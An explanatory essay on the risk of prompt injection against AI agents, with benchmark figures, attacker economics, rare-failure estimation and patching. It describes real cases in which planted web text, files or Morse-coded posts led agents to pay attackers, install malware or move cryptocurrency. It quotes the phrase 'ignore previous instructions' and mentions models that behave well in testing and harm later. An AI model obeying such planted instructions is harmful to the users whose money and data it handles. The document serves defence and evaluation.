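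Fable 5.1's coding results differ widely between the two kinds of test. On the benchmark's coding scenarios, an attacker with 15 attempts had a 0.3% chance of success. In the 40 Shade scenarios, the stronger attacker succeeded on 56.87% of single attempts. The scenarios differ, so the attacker does not account for the whole gap, but both figures come from the same report and describe the same product, with the same fallback to Opus 4.8. In that report, Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give "a false sense of security."

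The failure rate also depends on the route an attack takes. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks by the company's automated attacker. In a direct attack, the user tries to override the model's instructions. In OpenAI's tests of attacks hidden in emails, web pages and other content that an agent reads, the average failure rate was 3.77%, about 75 times as high. A buyer choosing a model for an email agent needs the second figure but could easily come across the first instead. OpenAI describes its later GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust" to prompt injection than Sol.

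### The best results so far

Some recent results are very good. In July, Willison (2026) quoted Anthropic's Boris Cherny calling Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet." The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that, with Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, no attack succeeded against the model in 129 browser scenarios.

Anthropic repeated the browser test for the Fable 5.1 report, with 110 web environments and ten attempts in each. The attacks came from professional testers, and Anthropic arranged each environment so that the model would encounter one. With its safeguards off, Fable 5.1 fell for 29 of the 1,100 attempts, spread over ten environments, and Anthropic judged all 29 to be low in severity. With auto mode on, it fell for none. Auto mode combines the probes, which inspect incoming text, with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions,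 so an attack has to get past both. Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 also had no failures in auto mode, and Fable 5 had one, after a fallback to Opus 4.8.

This is real progress, and it is more relevant to customers than a test of the bare model because it covers safeguards they can use. The sample is still small, though. If we count the 110 environments as the independent trials, rather than the 1,100 attempts, the rule of three allows a failure rate of up to 2.7% on attacks like these.

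The larger problem is that the attacks were not adapted to auto mode. The testers developed them on Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then applied them to the newer models, but nobody rewrote an attack after seeing auto mode block it. Spotlighting also looked nearly perfect until someone rewrote attacks to get past it. Auto mode may well hold up better, because its action classifier can stop a harmful step even after the model has been fooled, which spotlighting's prompt markers cannot do. Against the stronger Shade, the probes alone cut Opus 5's failure rate on coding tasks from 90.93% to 18.21%, but at least one attack still succeeded in every one of the 40 scenarios. That test did not include the action classifier.

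The best result against an attacker that learns is in computer use, where the agent works a screen with a mouse and keyboard. Gray Swan optimized Shade against the 14 test scenarios, and it succeeded in 2 of 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1 without probes. Only about 10% of the requests fell back to an older model, so the result mostly reflects Fable 5.1. But Sonnet 5's 0.3% failure rate on coding tasks looked nearly as reassuring until it was tested against the stronger version of Shade, which Gray Swan built for coding environments. In computer use, Sonnet 5 failed on 2.25% of attempts, about 30 times Fable 5.1's rate, despite having the best coding scores.

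Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that the small, cheap Haiku 5.5 largely matches Anthropic's frontier models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use, but that on another benchmark, from Gray Swan, attacks succeed against it more often than against the larger Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. Whether a buyer thought the cheap model was about as safe as the expensive ones would therefore depend on which of these results they saw.

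### The reply that such tests are too permissive

Anthropic cautions against reading the Shade results as forecasts because they reflect "a deliberately permissive threat model," one with generous assumptions about what the attacker knows and can do. Shade trains on the same scenarios it later attacks, and it gets 200 attempts at each. Real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they are targeting, and each failed attempt makes them more likely to be noticed. Anthropic considers the stronger Shade a useful stress test, but one with a more permissive threat model than any it expects in the real world.

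This is a good reason not to use 19.47% in the expected-loss formula as the share of real attacks that will succeed. An attacker who has to guess what the user asked for, which tools the agent has, and where the planted text will appear should do worse than Shade, perhaps much worse.

Both versions of Shade trained on the test scenarios and had 200 attempts at each, so the permissive threat model does not explain the gap between 0.3% and 19.47%. Anthropic attributes the stronger version's improvement to longer training and more varied attacks, which a determined attacker can also pay for. An operator who had run only the original test could not have told from its result that a 65-fold increase was possible.

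Shade's advantages over real attackers also vary by product. Anthropic's assumptions suit a company's internal coding agent, which has private files and unusual tools that an outsider has never seen, but they suit a consumer shopping agent less well. Someone who sells running shoes can guess that the user asked for them, knows that the agent can buy them, writes the page it reads, and can practice the attack on their own account. The operator might catch them by looking for customers who repeatedly send the agent to the same odd listing, but the shoppers they later target would not see the failed attempts.

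The coding tests are harder for the attacker than real life in one respect, because Shade trained only on earlier Claude models, while a seller can practice on the current one.

Anthropic plans to make the stronger Shade its main coding test. A future model could therefore fail on 5% of attempts, many times the 0.3% that Sonnet 5 once scored, and still be much harder to attack than Sonnet 5.

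## Are real attacks rare enough for averages to hold?

The success rates of attacks in the laboratory matter only in proportion to how often agents encounter attacks in real use. If one task in a million included a hostile page, a shopping agent that fell for every attack would lose an extra 0.02 cents per task on average. The operator could then keep the 6-cent bound from the clean test and ignore the attackers' skill.

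There are decent reasons to expect attacks to be rare. Most people who write on the web have nothing to gain from fooling an AI agent. Those who do try are often amateurs reusing a stock phrase, and they usually know much less about their target than the automated attackers that developers train in the lab.

In 2026, Google looked for real attacks on AI assistants and found mostly amateur ones. Its security staff searched several monthly snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of 2 to 3 billion pages per snapshot, and people reviewed what the software flagged. They found pranks, such as hidden text telling assistants to change their tone, and businesses trying to get assistants to recommend them. A few pages tried to steal data or delete files, but these looked like experiments by individual site owners. In 2025, researchers had published much better methods for stealing data, but Google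 saw no significant use of them.

### Eight pages in a million

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) gives a count, which Google did not publish. The researchers searched about half of the October 2025 Common Crawl, or 1.2 billion web addresses, for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions." Many pages with these phrases are tutorials or news stories about prompt injection, so they reviewed the matches to remove those. That left 12,075 confirmed injections on 9,676 pages across just 285 sites.

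The analysis of what the injections were for included about 3,300 more from two services that scan internet-connected servers. In the combined set, 54 templates account for 95% of cases. The most common is an instruction for an AI to return random numbers. Many of the injections are defensive. About 4,100 are meant to stop AI systems from reusing personal information or copyrighted text, and about 3,100 are meant to expose bots, for instance by instructing any AI that fills in a form to include a particular word. Some injections serve more than one purpose. About 1,500 promote a product, a business or a source, and only 13 are meant to extract secrets.

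Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the injections work. They picked 100 at random, showed the affected pages to 13 models in four formats, and asked for a summary each time, for a total of 5,200 trials. When the page was reduced to plain text, the models followed the planted instruction in 3.9% of trials, and the small models did so in 8%. In the formats that kept the page's structure, the rate was 0.2% to 1.1%, probably because the surrounding code shows that the instruction is hidden text.

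Some of that drop is less reassuring because it came from errors. Between a fifth and a quarter of the trials with full page code ended in an error because the page was too long for some models. But trials with snapshots of the page as a browser displays it rarely ended in errors, and their rate was also 1.1%.

The count works out to about 8 affected pages per million. If the shopping agent opens a dozen random pages per task, roughly one task in 10,000 will include a planted instruction. Closed-source models, the kind most commercial agents use, followed the instruction in 0.6% of trials. Even if every success cost the full $200, the loss would be

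12 × 0.000008 × 0.006 × $200 ≈ $0.0001 per task

or about a hundredth of a cent. An agent that obeyed every planted instruction, and lost $200 each time, would lose about 2 cents per task. This is a strong argument for averages, because it works whatever the attack success rate is.

The same figure explains why the operator's test contains almost no information about attacks. The chance that a random sample of 10,000 pages includes no planted instruction is

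(1 − 0.000008)^10,000 ≈ 92%

An agent that obeys everything it reads would therefore usually get the same clean result as one that nobody can fool. By the rule of three, a tester needs 300 attacks without a failure to show that fewer than 1% of attacks succeed, and would have to sample about 37 million random pages to find 300 affected ones. Most of those 300 pages would contain instructions of no use to a thief, such as requests for random numbers.

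The case for averages therefore depends only on how often attacks occur. The rate of 8 per million has to be, and remain, about right for the pages this agent reads.

### What the count misses

A keyword search finds only attacks that use the keywords. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the injections they found were attempts to replace the model's task outright, but most of their search phrases were of that type, so the figure partly reflects how they searched. Someone could post a fake review accusing a rival business of a safety hazard without using any of the phrases. The search could also miss other languages, text inside images, and sites that show one page to AI agents and another to everyone else. Khodayari and colleagues call their count a lower bound and do not say how far it is below the true number.

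Common Crawl also leaves out most pages behind a login, including much of social media, and it contains no email. Attackers can most easily control how often attacks appear in email, since the sender decides who receives the message.

Injections were generally rarer on popular sites, which supports relying on averages. But a shopping agent doesn't read pages at random, and Khodayari and colleagues found elevated rates on shopping and job-listing sites, even among the most popular.

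Attackers can also draw agents to their pages. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a fake documentation page for a Python library. The attacker packed it with search terms so that it would rank highly in searches for the library or for help with installation errors, and hid text instructing AI agents to fix an error by buying a $3 license key. The page is one of billions, but a coding agent that searches for that library could easily open it first. The attacker also knows roughly what anyone making that search wants, which partly makes up for not knowing the user.

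### When an attack pays

Google writes that attackers generally weigh costs against benefits, and that until recently prompt injection had a reputation for being exotic and difficult. If so, the low frequency is partly a result of low rewards. For someone who wants money, an attack is worthwhile when

agents reached × success rate × gain per success > cost of the attack

Suppose 100,000 agents read a page, and the attack works on 0.1% of them and earns the attacker $20 each time. The income is 100,000 × 0.001 × $20 = $2,000. An attacker who can write and place the text for $500 makes $1,500 in profit, even though 99.9% of the agents resisted.

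As more people use agents, an attacker's page reaches more of them, and the attacker's cost barely changes because every agent reads the same page. If the page reached a million agents instead of 100,000, developers would have to cut the attack's success rate from 0.1% to 0.01% to keep the attacker's income at $2,000.

The attacker's gain also depends on what the agents are permitted to do. An agent that can only summarize pages has no money to steal, although it can still give its user bad advice. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* cites a 2026 survey by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures in which 36% of consumers had given agents access to their email and 20% had given access to financial accounts. If only a fifth of the 100,000 agents could pay, the attacker would earn $400 and lose $100 overall. If half of them could pay, the attacker would earn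 $1,000 from the same page and make a profit, with no change in the model or the text.

Permissions can also raise the success rate, because an agent that pays without asking gives the user no chance to notice the fraud.

These attacks are probably getting easier to carry out. Google expects criminals to use their own AI agents to automate more of the work. Underhill (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals are developing tools for attacking agents this way. Help Net Security reports that the security company Forcepoint saw the same templates on several sites and took this as a sign of organized tooling, although neither Forcepoint nor Google found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

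This is a problem for anyone who estimates the loss by multiplying a measured attack frequency by a measured success rate, because the frequency depends partly on the success rate. If a new trick raises the success rate from 0.1% to 1%, the attack that was worth $2,000 becomes worth $20,000, and more people will try it. The expected loss then rises more than tenfold. In the mixture formula, ε changes with how well attacks work.

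### When a low success rate deters

A low success rate deters attackers when each attempt costs them something. Suppose a thief spends $5 worth of effort researching each target, and a success brings in $200. The attack pays only if it works more than 2.5% of the time, and at 0.1% the thief loses an average of $4.80 per attempt. The expense of research probably protects people from many carefully tailored emails today. It will protect them less if AI can do the research for 10 cents per target, because the thief would then break even at a success rate of only 0.05%.

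Failed attacks can also deter attackers if someone acts on them. In the summarizing trials, closed-source models pointed out the injection about a quarter of the time. If the first warning got the page taken down, the page would reach only about four such agents on average. At a 0.6% success rate and $20 per success, it would earn the attacker about 48 cents.

Nobody currently seems to do this on any scale. Khodayari and colleagues found that, of the affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection at that time. Site owners had placed most of these injections themselves and so had no reason to remove them, but the persistence also means that a warning in one user's chat window rarely gets an injection removed.

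A spending limit caps what an attacker can gain from each agent, but the attacker can ask for less. In SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*, Zscaler's Amit Banker suspects that attackers request $1 to $5 to stay within agents' spending limits and avoid fraud alerts. At $3 per success and a 0.1% success rate, an attacker needs about 670,000 agents to visit a page to earn $2,000, which is more than most pages could attract. If one agent in ten pays, the attacker needs fewer than 7,000.

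The break-even condition doesn't apply to vandals, who aren't after money and may be happy with a single success.

### Attempts in the wild

Google found 32% more malicious injections in its February 2026 scan than in its November 2025 scan. At that pace, the number would triple in a year. But three months is a short period, and the percentage is hard to interpret without the underlying count, since an increase from 25 pages to 33 would also be 32%.

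*Fooling AI Agents*, from Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, gives more detail on what attackers want. The most common aim in its data was to produce irrelevant output (28.6%), and one page includes an instruction for AI readers to print the word "cabbage" five million times. Next came destroying data (14.2%) and getting past AI content moderation (9.5%). These are shares of what the company's systems detected, so they don't measure how common any of these attacks are on the web.

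Several of the 12 cases Unit 42 describes are attempts to take money. Two sites contain instructions for agents to send $5,000 through PayPal. Another has hidden text, presented as a critical system override, instructing agents to buy a $45 pair of running shoes and pay immediately by card.

Unit 42 says that attackers are now using prompt injection as a weapon, but it has much stronger evidence of attempts than of successes. Its most elaborate case is a scam advertisement with 24 injection attempts on one page, all meant to persuade an AI reviewer to approve the ad. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack fooled a deployed ad checker.

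Zscaler tested the $3 scam in a sandbox, using an agent with payment tools and no spending limit. Of the 26 models it tried, four paid. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received only larger payments than the page asked for, so there is no sign that any agent outside the test paid in cryptocurrency. The page also accepted card payments, which outsiders can't see.

Zscaler's findings also include the running-shoe site, one of ten sites the company links to a single GitHub account. The two companies were therefore partly watching the same attacker, so their findings are weaker evidence of a wide trend than two independent discoveries would be.

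### Demonstrations and victims

Many of the best-known attacks were demonstrations by researchers. In 2025, researchers showed that an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data without the user clicking on anything, an attack known as EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral call it the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, meaning that the weakness was in a commercial product. The same year, researchers at the browser maker Brave planted instructions in a web page and got Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, to follow them when asked for a summary. Unit 42 counts this as a proof of concept and contrasts such demonstrations with the milder manipulation that people had mostly seen in practice.

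Researchers often demonstrate attacks on AI agents. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counts four research teams that broke AI agents within about ten days in July. Operators can learn from these demonstrations how easily a skilled person can break a particular product, but not how often anyone tries. News coverage of a busy month for researchers can be mistaken for a rise in real attacks.

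TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reports a case that is closer to a real attack. Researchers at Forever Security found a file in a customer's downloads folder, disguised as engineering notes, with instructions for AI agents to install malware and send out session tokens, which can give an attacker access to the user's accounts. The researchers stopped the attack before it did meaningful damage. They think a compromised website put the file there, but couldn't confirm it. When they reproduced the attack, it worked on both OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

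At least one attack has caused a large loss. According to an AI-written summary in OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), an attacker posted a message in Morse code on X. The chatbot Grok decoded it. Bankrbot, an AI agent that can move cryptocurrency, took the decoded text as an order and transferred 3 billion tokens, worth $150,000 to $200,000, out of a wallet linked to Grok. Giskard (2026), a company that sells AI security testing, writes that about 80% of the money came back, but only after the token's community had identified the attacker.

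This attacker needed to reach only one agent. An operator would need 2.5 million tasks without any other failures to cover a $150,000 loss from a budget of 6 cents per task.

The attack depended on Bankrbot's permission to make transfers in response to Grok's replies. Zealynx, a security company, reports that an earlier version had refused to make such transfers, and that its developers removed this safeguard before launch. Against the earlier version, the attacker's expected gain from the Morse code message would have been close to zero.

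## Can adversarial testing supply the missing bound?

Ordinary tasks contain almost no attacks, so an operator who wants to know the attack success rate has to attack the agent. Large developers do this routinely, with paid experts, public contests and automated attackers. These tests can show that the worst case is worse than the operator thought, but not that it is better.

Suppose a tester writes a product page that makes the shopping agent spend $200 on the wrong shoes. The worst case is then a loss of at least $200, and nobody can dispute it, because the tester can produce the page. If L(x) is the loss on input x, and the tester tries n inputs, then

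largest of L(x₁), ..., L(xₙ) ≤ largest L(x) over every possible x

More adversarial testing can reveal greater harm than earlier tests did, which raises the lower bound on the worst case. A month of failed attacks doesn't change that bound or lower the maximum possible harm. The shopping agent's card limit caps the loss at $200, so one malicious page that gets it to spend the full amount establishes the worst case exactly, and only how often that would happen is unknown. An email agent has no such limit, so a tester who gets it to forward one private message doesn't know whether other wording would make it forward the whole mailbox.

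Operators can still learn something from failed attacks. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* suggests treating a red team (people or programs that attack a system to test it) as a process that generates inputs and has some probability of generating a bad one. The rule of three then applies to that process. If 1,000 independent attempts all fail, the red team's success rate is at most 0.3% at 95% confidence. This bound covers attackers whose methods are like the red team's or worse, but not attackers with better methods.

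According to Anthropic's early 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, had never succeeded in computer use against Opus 4.5 with extended thinking on. But a stronger version of Shade succeeded on 28.0% of single attempts.

### How success grows with attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

probability of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

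At p = 0.4%, an attacker with 15 attempts has a 5.8% chance of succeeding at least once. With 173 attempts the chance is 50%, and with 1,000 it is 98%. Sellers who practice on their own copy of the shopping agent can make 1,000 attempts, so a low success rate per attempt protects the operator less than it seems to.

After n failed attempts, the 95% upper bound on p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is the value that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. If p is that high, an attacker who makes another n attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. So 200 failed attempts can't rule out, at 95% confidence, a 95% chance that the next 200 will include a success.

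That is the pessimistic reading. Someone who starts by treating every success rate as equally likely would still put the chance of a success in the next 200 attempts at about half. To show at 95% confidence that an attacker with 200 attempts has less than a 5% chance of succeeding, a tester needs about 11,700 attempts on the same scenario, all of them failures. That is about 58 for each attempt the attacker will make.

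Real attempts are not independent, and the table shows how far measured results fall below the formula's values. The first two rows come from versions of Gray Swan's fixed attack set with different scenarios. For the last two, Shade made 200 attempts at each scenario. The models had no safeguards specific to prompt injection, with the possible exception of GPT-5.6 Sol's public version.

| Test | Success on one attempt | Attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
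|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, fixed attack set (September) | 0.4% | 15 | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, fixed attack set (July) | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | over 99.99% | 78.6% |
| Opus 5, computer use (July) | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7.1% |

The gap for Opus 5 on the fixed set is small and could come from rounding. Anthropic rounds the single-attempt rate to 0.4%, and a true rate of 0.35% would predict 5.1%. At ten attempts, the measured 3.6% is close to the predicted 3.9%. Rounding can't explain the gaps in the other rows.

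Averaging over unequal scenarios produces this kind of gap. If half of all attempts succeed in one scenario and none succeed in another, the average rate is 25%. At that rate, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed 94% of the time. But attempts can succeed only in the first scenario, so the measured share of scenarios broken never passes 50%, however many attempts are made.

Given 200 attempts at each scenario, the attacker broke 78.6% of scenarios against Opus 4.6. That would be 11 out of 14, if this test had as many scenarios as Anthropic's later versions. If all the scenarios had been equally vulnerable, the chance of any surviving 200 attempts would have been negligible. Safeguards nearly halved the single-attempt success rate, from 17.8% to 9.7%, but the attacker still broke 57.1% of scenarios in 200 attempts. Anthropic expects lower rates in real deployments.

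A gap alone doesn't prove that scenarios differ, since it could also arise if an attacker kept retrying variations on one bad idea. But Anthropic reported that in the July test of Opus 5, all the successes, about 15 in 2,800 attempts, came from one scenario. The success rate was about 7.5% in that scenario and zero in the other 13.

An attacker who can choose which task to target will care about the 7.5% success rate in the worst scenario. At that rate, at least one of fifteen independent attempts succeeds 69% of the time, compared with 8% at the average rate of 0.54%. Operators would learn more from the worst-scenario rate than from the average, and more still from knowing what the scenario was, since they might be able to stop the agent from doing that task.

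### Estimating failures nobody has seen

Two lines of research try to get past the limits of search by estimating how likely a failure is before anyone has found one.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) extrapolates from the queries in a sample that are most likely to produce a bad answer. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so every query has some probability of producing a given bad answer, even if it is one in a billion. For a specific answer, a tester can calculate that probability from the probabilities the model assigns to each word, without waiting for the answer to appear.

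The researchers then apply extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate a hundred-year flood from a few decades of records. In their model, p is the probability that the worst query in a sample produces the bad answer, and −ln p shrinks by a constant factor each time the sample grows tenfold. If −ln p is 20 for the worst of 100 queries and 14 for the worst of 1,000, it has fallen by 30%. Three more tenfold steps bring it to 14 × 0.7³ = 4.8, or p = 0.8%. The tester can therefore forecast that the worst of a million queries will produce the bad answer about once in 120 tries, despite having seen only probabilities below one in a million.

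Their forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. They improve on the rule of three, which uses only the fact that no failure occurred and ignores how close each query came to causing one. The forecasts hold only if the tail of the distribution keeps its shape beyond the sample and later queries come from the same source as the tested ones.

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI alignment, proposes estimating the probability of a catastrophe from the network's internals. The method starts with a mathematical description of the input distribution and calculates, layer by layer, how the network transforms it. The last layer belongs to a detector that outputs 1 for a catastrophe, so the estimate is the probability that the final description assigns to 1. In the simplest version, the description at each layer is a multivariate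 bell curve, with averages and correlations chosen to match those the previous layer would produce.

Such a method could in principle estimate probabilities far too small to measure by sampling. If a catastrophe requires 20 internal features to be active at once, and each is active on 1% of inputs, the estimate is 0.01^20, or 10^−40. But that multiplication assumes the features are independent, and the estimate can be wrong if they aren't. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a network whose first layer computes a complicated yes-or-no property of the input and whose second layer computes it again and checks whether the two answers agree. They always do, but a layer-by-layer estimate that doesn't account for the repeated computation treats them as two independent coin flips and puts the chance of agreement at 50%.

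The group considers this layer-by-layer framework fundamentally flawed and presents it mainly because it is easy to explain. Its methods had not beaten importance sampling in experiments. In importance sampling, a tester oversamples inputs likely to cause failures and then corrects for the oversampling. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) later compared the two approaches on small language models and found that importance sampling did better than extrapolating from the models' internals, though both beat plain sampling.

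Better versions of either method would still estimate how rare failures are under a stated distribution. If D is that distribution and an attacker makes some inputs up to M times as likely as they are under D, then

failure rate under attack ≤ M × failure rate under D

M might be 2 when shoppers' habits change, but a seller who gets a one-in-a-trillion page into one task in 100 raises M to 10 billion. If the agent always fails on that page, the failure rate rises from 10^−12 to 1%, even though the original estimate was correct.

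Rarity slows down an attacker who searches at random, because finding a one-in-a-trillion page takes about a trillion tries, but few attackers search that way. Suppose the page needs four particular phrases, each of which turns up in one try out of 1,000. An attacker who sees the agent become slightly more compliant after each correct phrase can find them one at a time, in about 4,000 tries.

The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that its estimates might be "highly uninformative" about what happens in practice if the inputs change. It suggests adding noise to the training inputs to widen the distribution, or using the red team's own method of generating attacks as the distribution. The second idea would estimate the red team's chance of success more precisely, even when that chance is too small to observe, but the estimate would still apply only to that red team. The group is also mainly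 concerned with a different problem, a model that behaves well in testing and deliberately causes harm later. A rough estimate might be enough to tell such a model from a harmless one, because a model that intends harm should fail far more often than one that could cause harm only by accident.

### What a certificate covers

Certified robustness is the one approach in machine learning that gives worst-case guarantees about a model's output. A certificate is a proof that the output stays the same for every input in a defined set, including inputs nobody has tested.

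Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed how to do this for large image classifiers. Their method adds random noise to a picture many times, classifies each noisy copy, and takes the most common answer. If that answer comes up with probability at least a, and every other answer with probability at most b, then no change to the picture smaller than

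R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(a) − Φ⁻¹(b))

can alter the result. Here σ is the amount of noise, R is the distance between the two pictures when each is treated as a long list of pixel values, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into standard deviations on a bell curve. With σ = 0.5, a = 0.99 and b = 0.01, R is about 1.16. Because the method estimates a and b by sampling, the guarantee has a small, known chance of being wrong, but it holds against attackers of any skill.

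The certificate covers only small changes to an image. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the classifier was both correct and certified at a distance of 0.5 for 49% of test images. A change of that size, spread evenly over a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, moves each color value by about a third of a step on a 255-step brightness scale. The certificate doesn't apply if an attacker swaps the photograph for a different one.

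Researchers have extended the idea to text by choosing a different set. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019), Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues trained models whose predictions they could certify against every combination of swaps from a list of similar words. A long review can have more such combinations than anyone could test, so this result is much stronger than a search that found no failures. But the guarantee covers only attackers who start from someone else's review and keep its structure.

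A seller who wants to fool the shopping agent writes the listing from scratch, so there is no original text for it to be close to. A false claim that the cheaper shoes have been discontinued may look nothing like any sentence in the test set. Requiring the agent to make the same purchase for every possible text would make it robust to fake reviews, but it would also have to ignore genuine ones. A useful guarantee over all text would let the purchase change only for good reasons, and nobody knows how to prove that about a large language model.

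### OpenAI's case for testing and patching

OpenAI keeps attacking its own agent so that it can fix weaknesses before anyone else finds them. In December 2025, it described how it had trained a language model by reinforcement learning to write prompt injections against ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent. The model sends a draft attack to a simulator, which runs the browser agent on it and returns everything the agent did, along with the agent's private reasoning. The model revises and retests the draft several times before settling on an attack.

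OpenAI reports that the attacker can lead the agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or hundreds of steps, and that the attacker found strategies missing from both the company's human red teaming and outside reports. When the attacker finds a new class of attack, OpenAI trains the agent to resist it and uses the record of the attack to improve monitoring and other safeguards. It does the same with attacks it sees outsiders using. One of the attacker's discoveries led to a new version of the agent, which OpenAI had already given to all Atlas users.

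If OpenAI's attacker is better than every outside attacker, outsiders will probably miss the attacks it misses, and a test that finds no attacks gives a real bound. OpenAI has reasons to think it has an advantage. It can read the agent's private reasoning, it knows the defenses, and it has far more computing power than most criminals. It also expects its attacker to improve as its models do.

Better models help outside attackers as well as OpenAI's automated one. There are many outsiders, with different ideas, and each needs only one weakness that OpenAI's attacker missed. The automated attacker found strategies that human testers had overlooked, which is good evidence of its value but also shows that a capable team can search hard and miss things.

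Even when outsiders find a weakness first, patching helps by shortening the time an attack works. Suppose a seller spends $500 developing a page that exploits the weakness and earns $200 a day from it. If the operator fixes the weakness in two days, the seller loses $100, but if the fix takes a week, the seller makes $900. The operator also loses more the longer the fix takes. If agents carry out 100,000 shopping tasks a day, 1% of them are exposed, and half of those attacks succeed at $200 each, the operator loses $100,000 for every day of delay. In Christiano's low-stakes bound, fast patching reduces k, the number of decisions an agent makes before developers can retrain it, but this doesn't help when even a single loss would be intolerable.

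OpenAI doesn't claim that the patching process will end. It compares prompt injection to scams, calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'," and describes deterministic guarantees as challenging. It also advises people to use the agent without logging in to their accounts when possible, which suggests that it doesn't think patching is enough.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reached a similar view the same month, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025). In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form, and a badly written website runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the website's own command and the user's text to the database separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. The Centre warned that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the same way, because a language model has no such separation between instructions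 and other text.

Both statements predict what engineers will manage, but neither proves that a solution is impossible. In July, The Decoder set OpenAI's admission beside Opus 5's clean browser results and suggested that Anthropic might have solved the browser version of the problem. 129 clean scenarios are not enough to show that.

### Evidence that patching is winning

Whether patching outpaces attack depends on how often attackers find new working methods and how long each method works before a patch stops it. If attackers find λ methods a month and each works for T months, then on average λT methods work at any given time. For example, if they find four a month and each lasts a week, about one works at any given time. If an operator halves the time to a patch but attackers start finding methods twice as fast, the average stays the same.

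OpenAI calls its early results promising, but its account includes no attack success rates from before and after the update, and no figures for λ or T. Counting patches wouldn't show how many weaknesses remain either, because a company that fixes 50 attacks a month might be close to running out of weaknesses or might never run out.

The most useful evidence would be how long it takes to find the next successful attack. An operator could have new expert teams attack each fully patched release on the same budget, and record how many hours they need to find a method that works. If the median rose from 5 hours to 50 and then to 500, defenders would be winning. Retraining an automated attacker on each release, with the same amount of compute each time, would be a cheaper version of this test.

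Published comparisons mostly fall short of this. With safeguards off, the attacks in Anthropic's browser test succeeded on 31.5% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 3.70% against its successor, Opus 5. That is a large improvement, but at least in the September version of the test, the attacks were not written for the newest models. Anthropic has also run live bug bounties, in which outsiders attack its latest model, and these come much closer to what an operator needs. The one for Opus 5 was still being set up when the model came out in July.

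Public contests could provide similar evidence if organizers counted distinct attack methods instead of successful attacks. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a competition in which successes rose steadily, but the rise could have come from new methods or from reused templates. If the number of distinct methods leveled off while skilled people kept trying, that would suggest that few new ones were left to find.

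Operators could also check who finds attacks first. OpenAI says it is discovering new strategies before they appear in real attacks. To test this, it could publish the share of real attacks that its own testing had already found, and how long each of the others worked before it was fixed. Testing the agent on reworded versions of patched attacks would show whether it had learned to resist the method or only the examples.

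Losses in live use matter most, but they are easy to misread. They may fall because attackers have moved to another product, so an operator needs to know the loss per exposure to an attack as well as the loss per task. The operator also can't count attacks it doesn't notice. To get around this, it can plant harmless injections at a known rate in pages that live agents read, and count how many the agents obey. People who have seen the latest patches would need to rewrite these injections regularly, or they would become another fixed attack set.

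## When can an average still bound the harm?

Testing and patching don't give the operator an upper limit on what attackers can take. The 6-cent average from the clean test can still bound the harm on other inputs if something restricts what attackers do. Such restrictions include caps on how much more likely any input can become, on the share of tasks that attackers reach, and on the number of different messages they can send, as well as a correction after every mistake.

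Let L(x) be the expected loss on input x, which is between $0 and the card limit of $200. Let p(x) be the probability of x in testing and q(x) its probability in deployment. The tested average A is the sum of p(x) × L(x) over all inputs. Based on the 10,000 clean tasks, A is at most $0.06.

### A cap on how much likelier an input can become

Suppose that no input becomes more than B times as likely as it was in testing, so q(x) ≤ B × p(x) for every x. Multiplying both sides by L(x) and adding up over all inputs gives

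expected loss in deployment ≤ B × A

If B is 2, the shopping agent loses at most $0.12 per task.

The true worst case can be lower than this bound. An adversary under such a cap does the most damage by putting all the weight on the worst 1/B of ordinary inputs. *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (2020) derives the resulting loss, which is the average over that share. If the agent lost six cents on every task, reweighting couldn't raise the loss. But if 3 tasks in 10,000 lose $200 and the rest lose nothing, the worst half of tasks contains every failure, so the average loss doubles when B is 2. It keeps growing in proportion to B until B reaches about 3,300, when the adversary can make every task a failure and only the card limit still bounds the loss.

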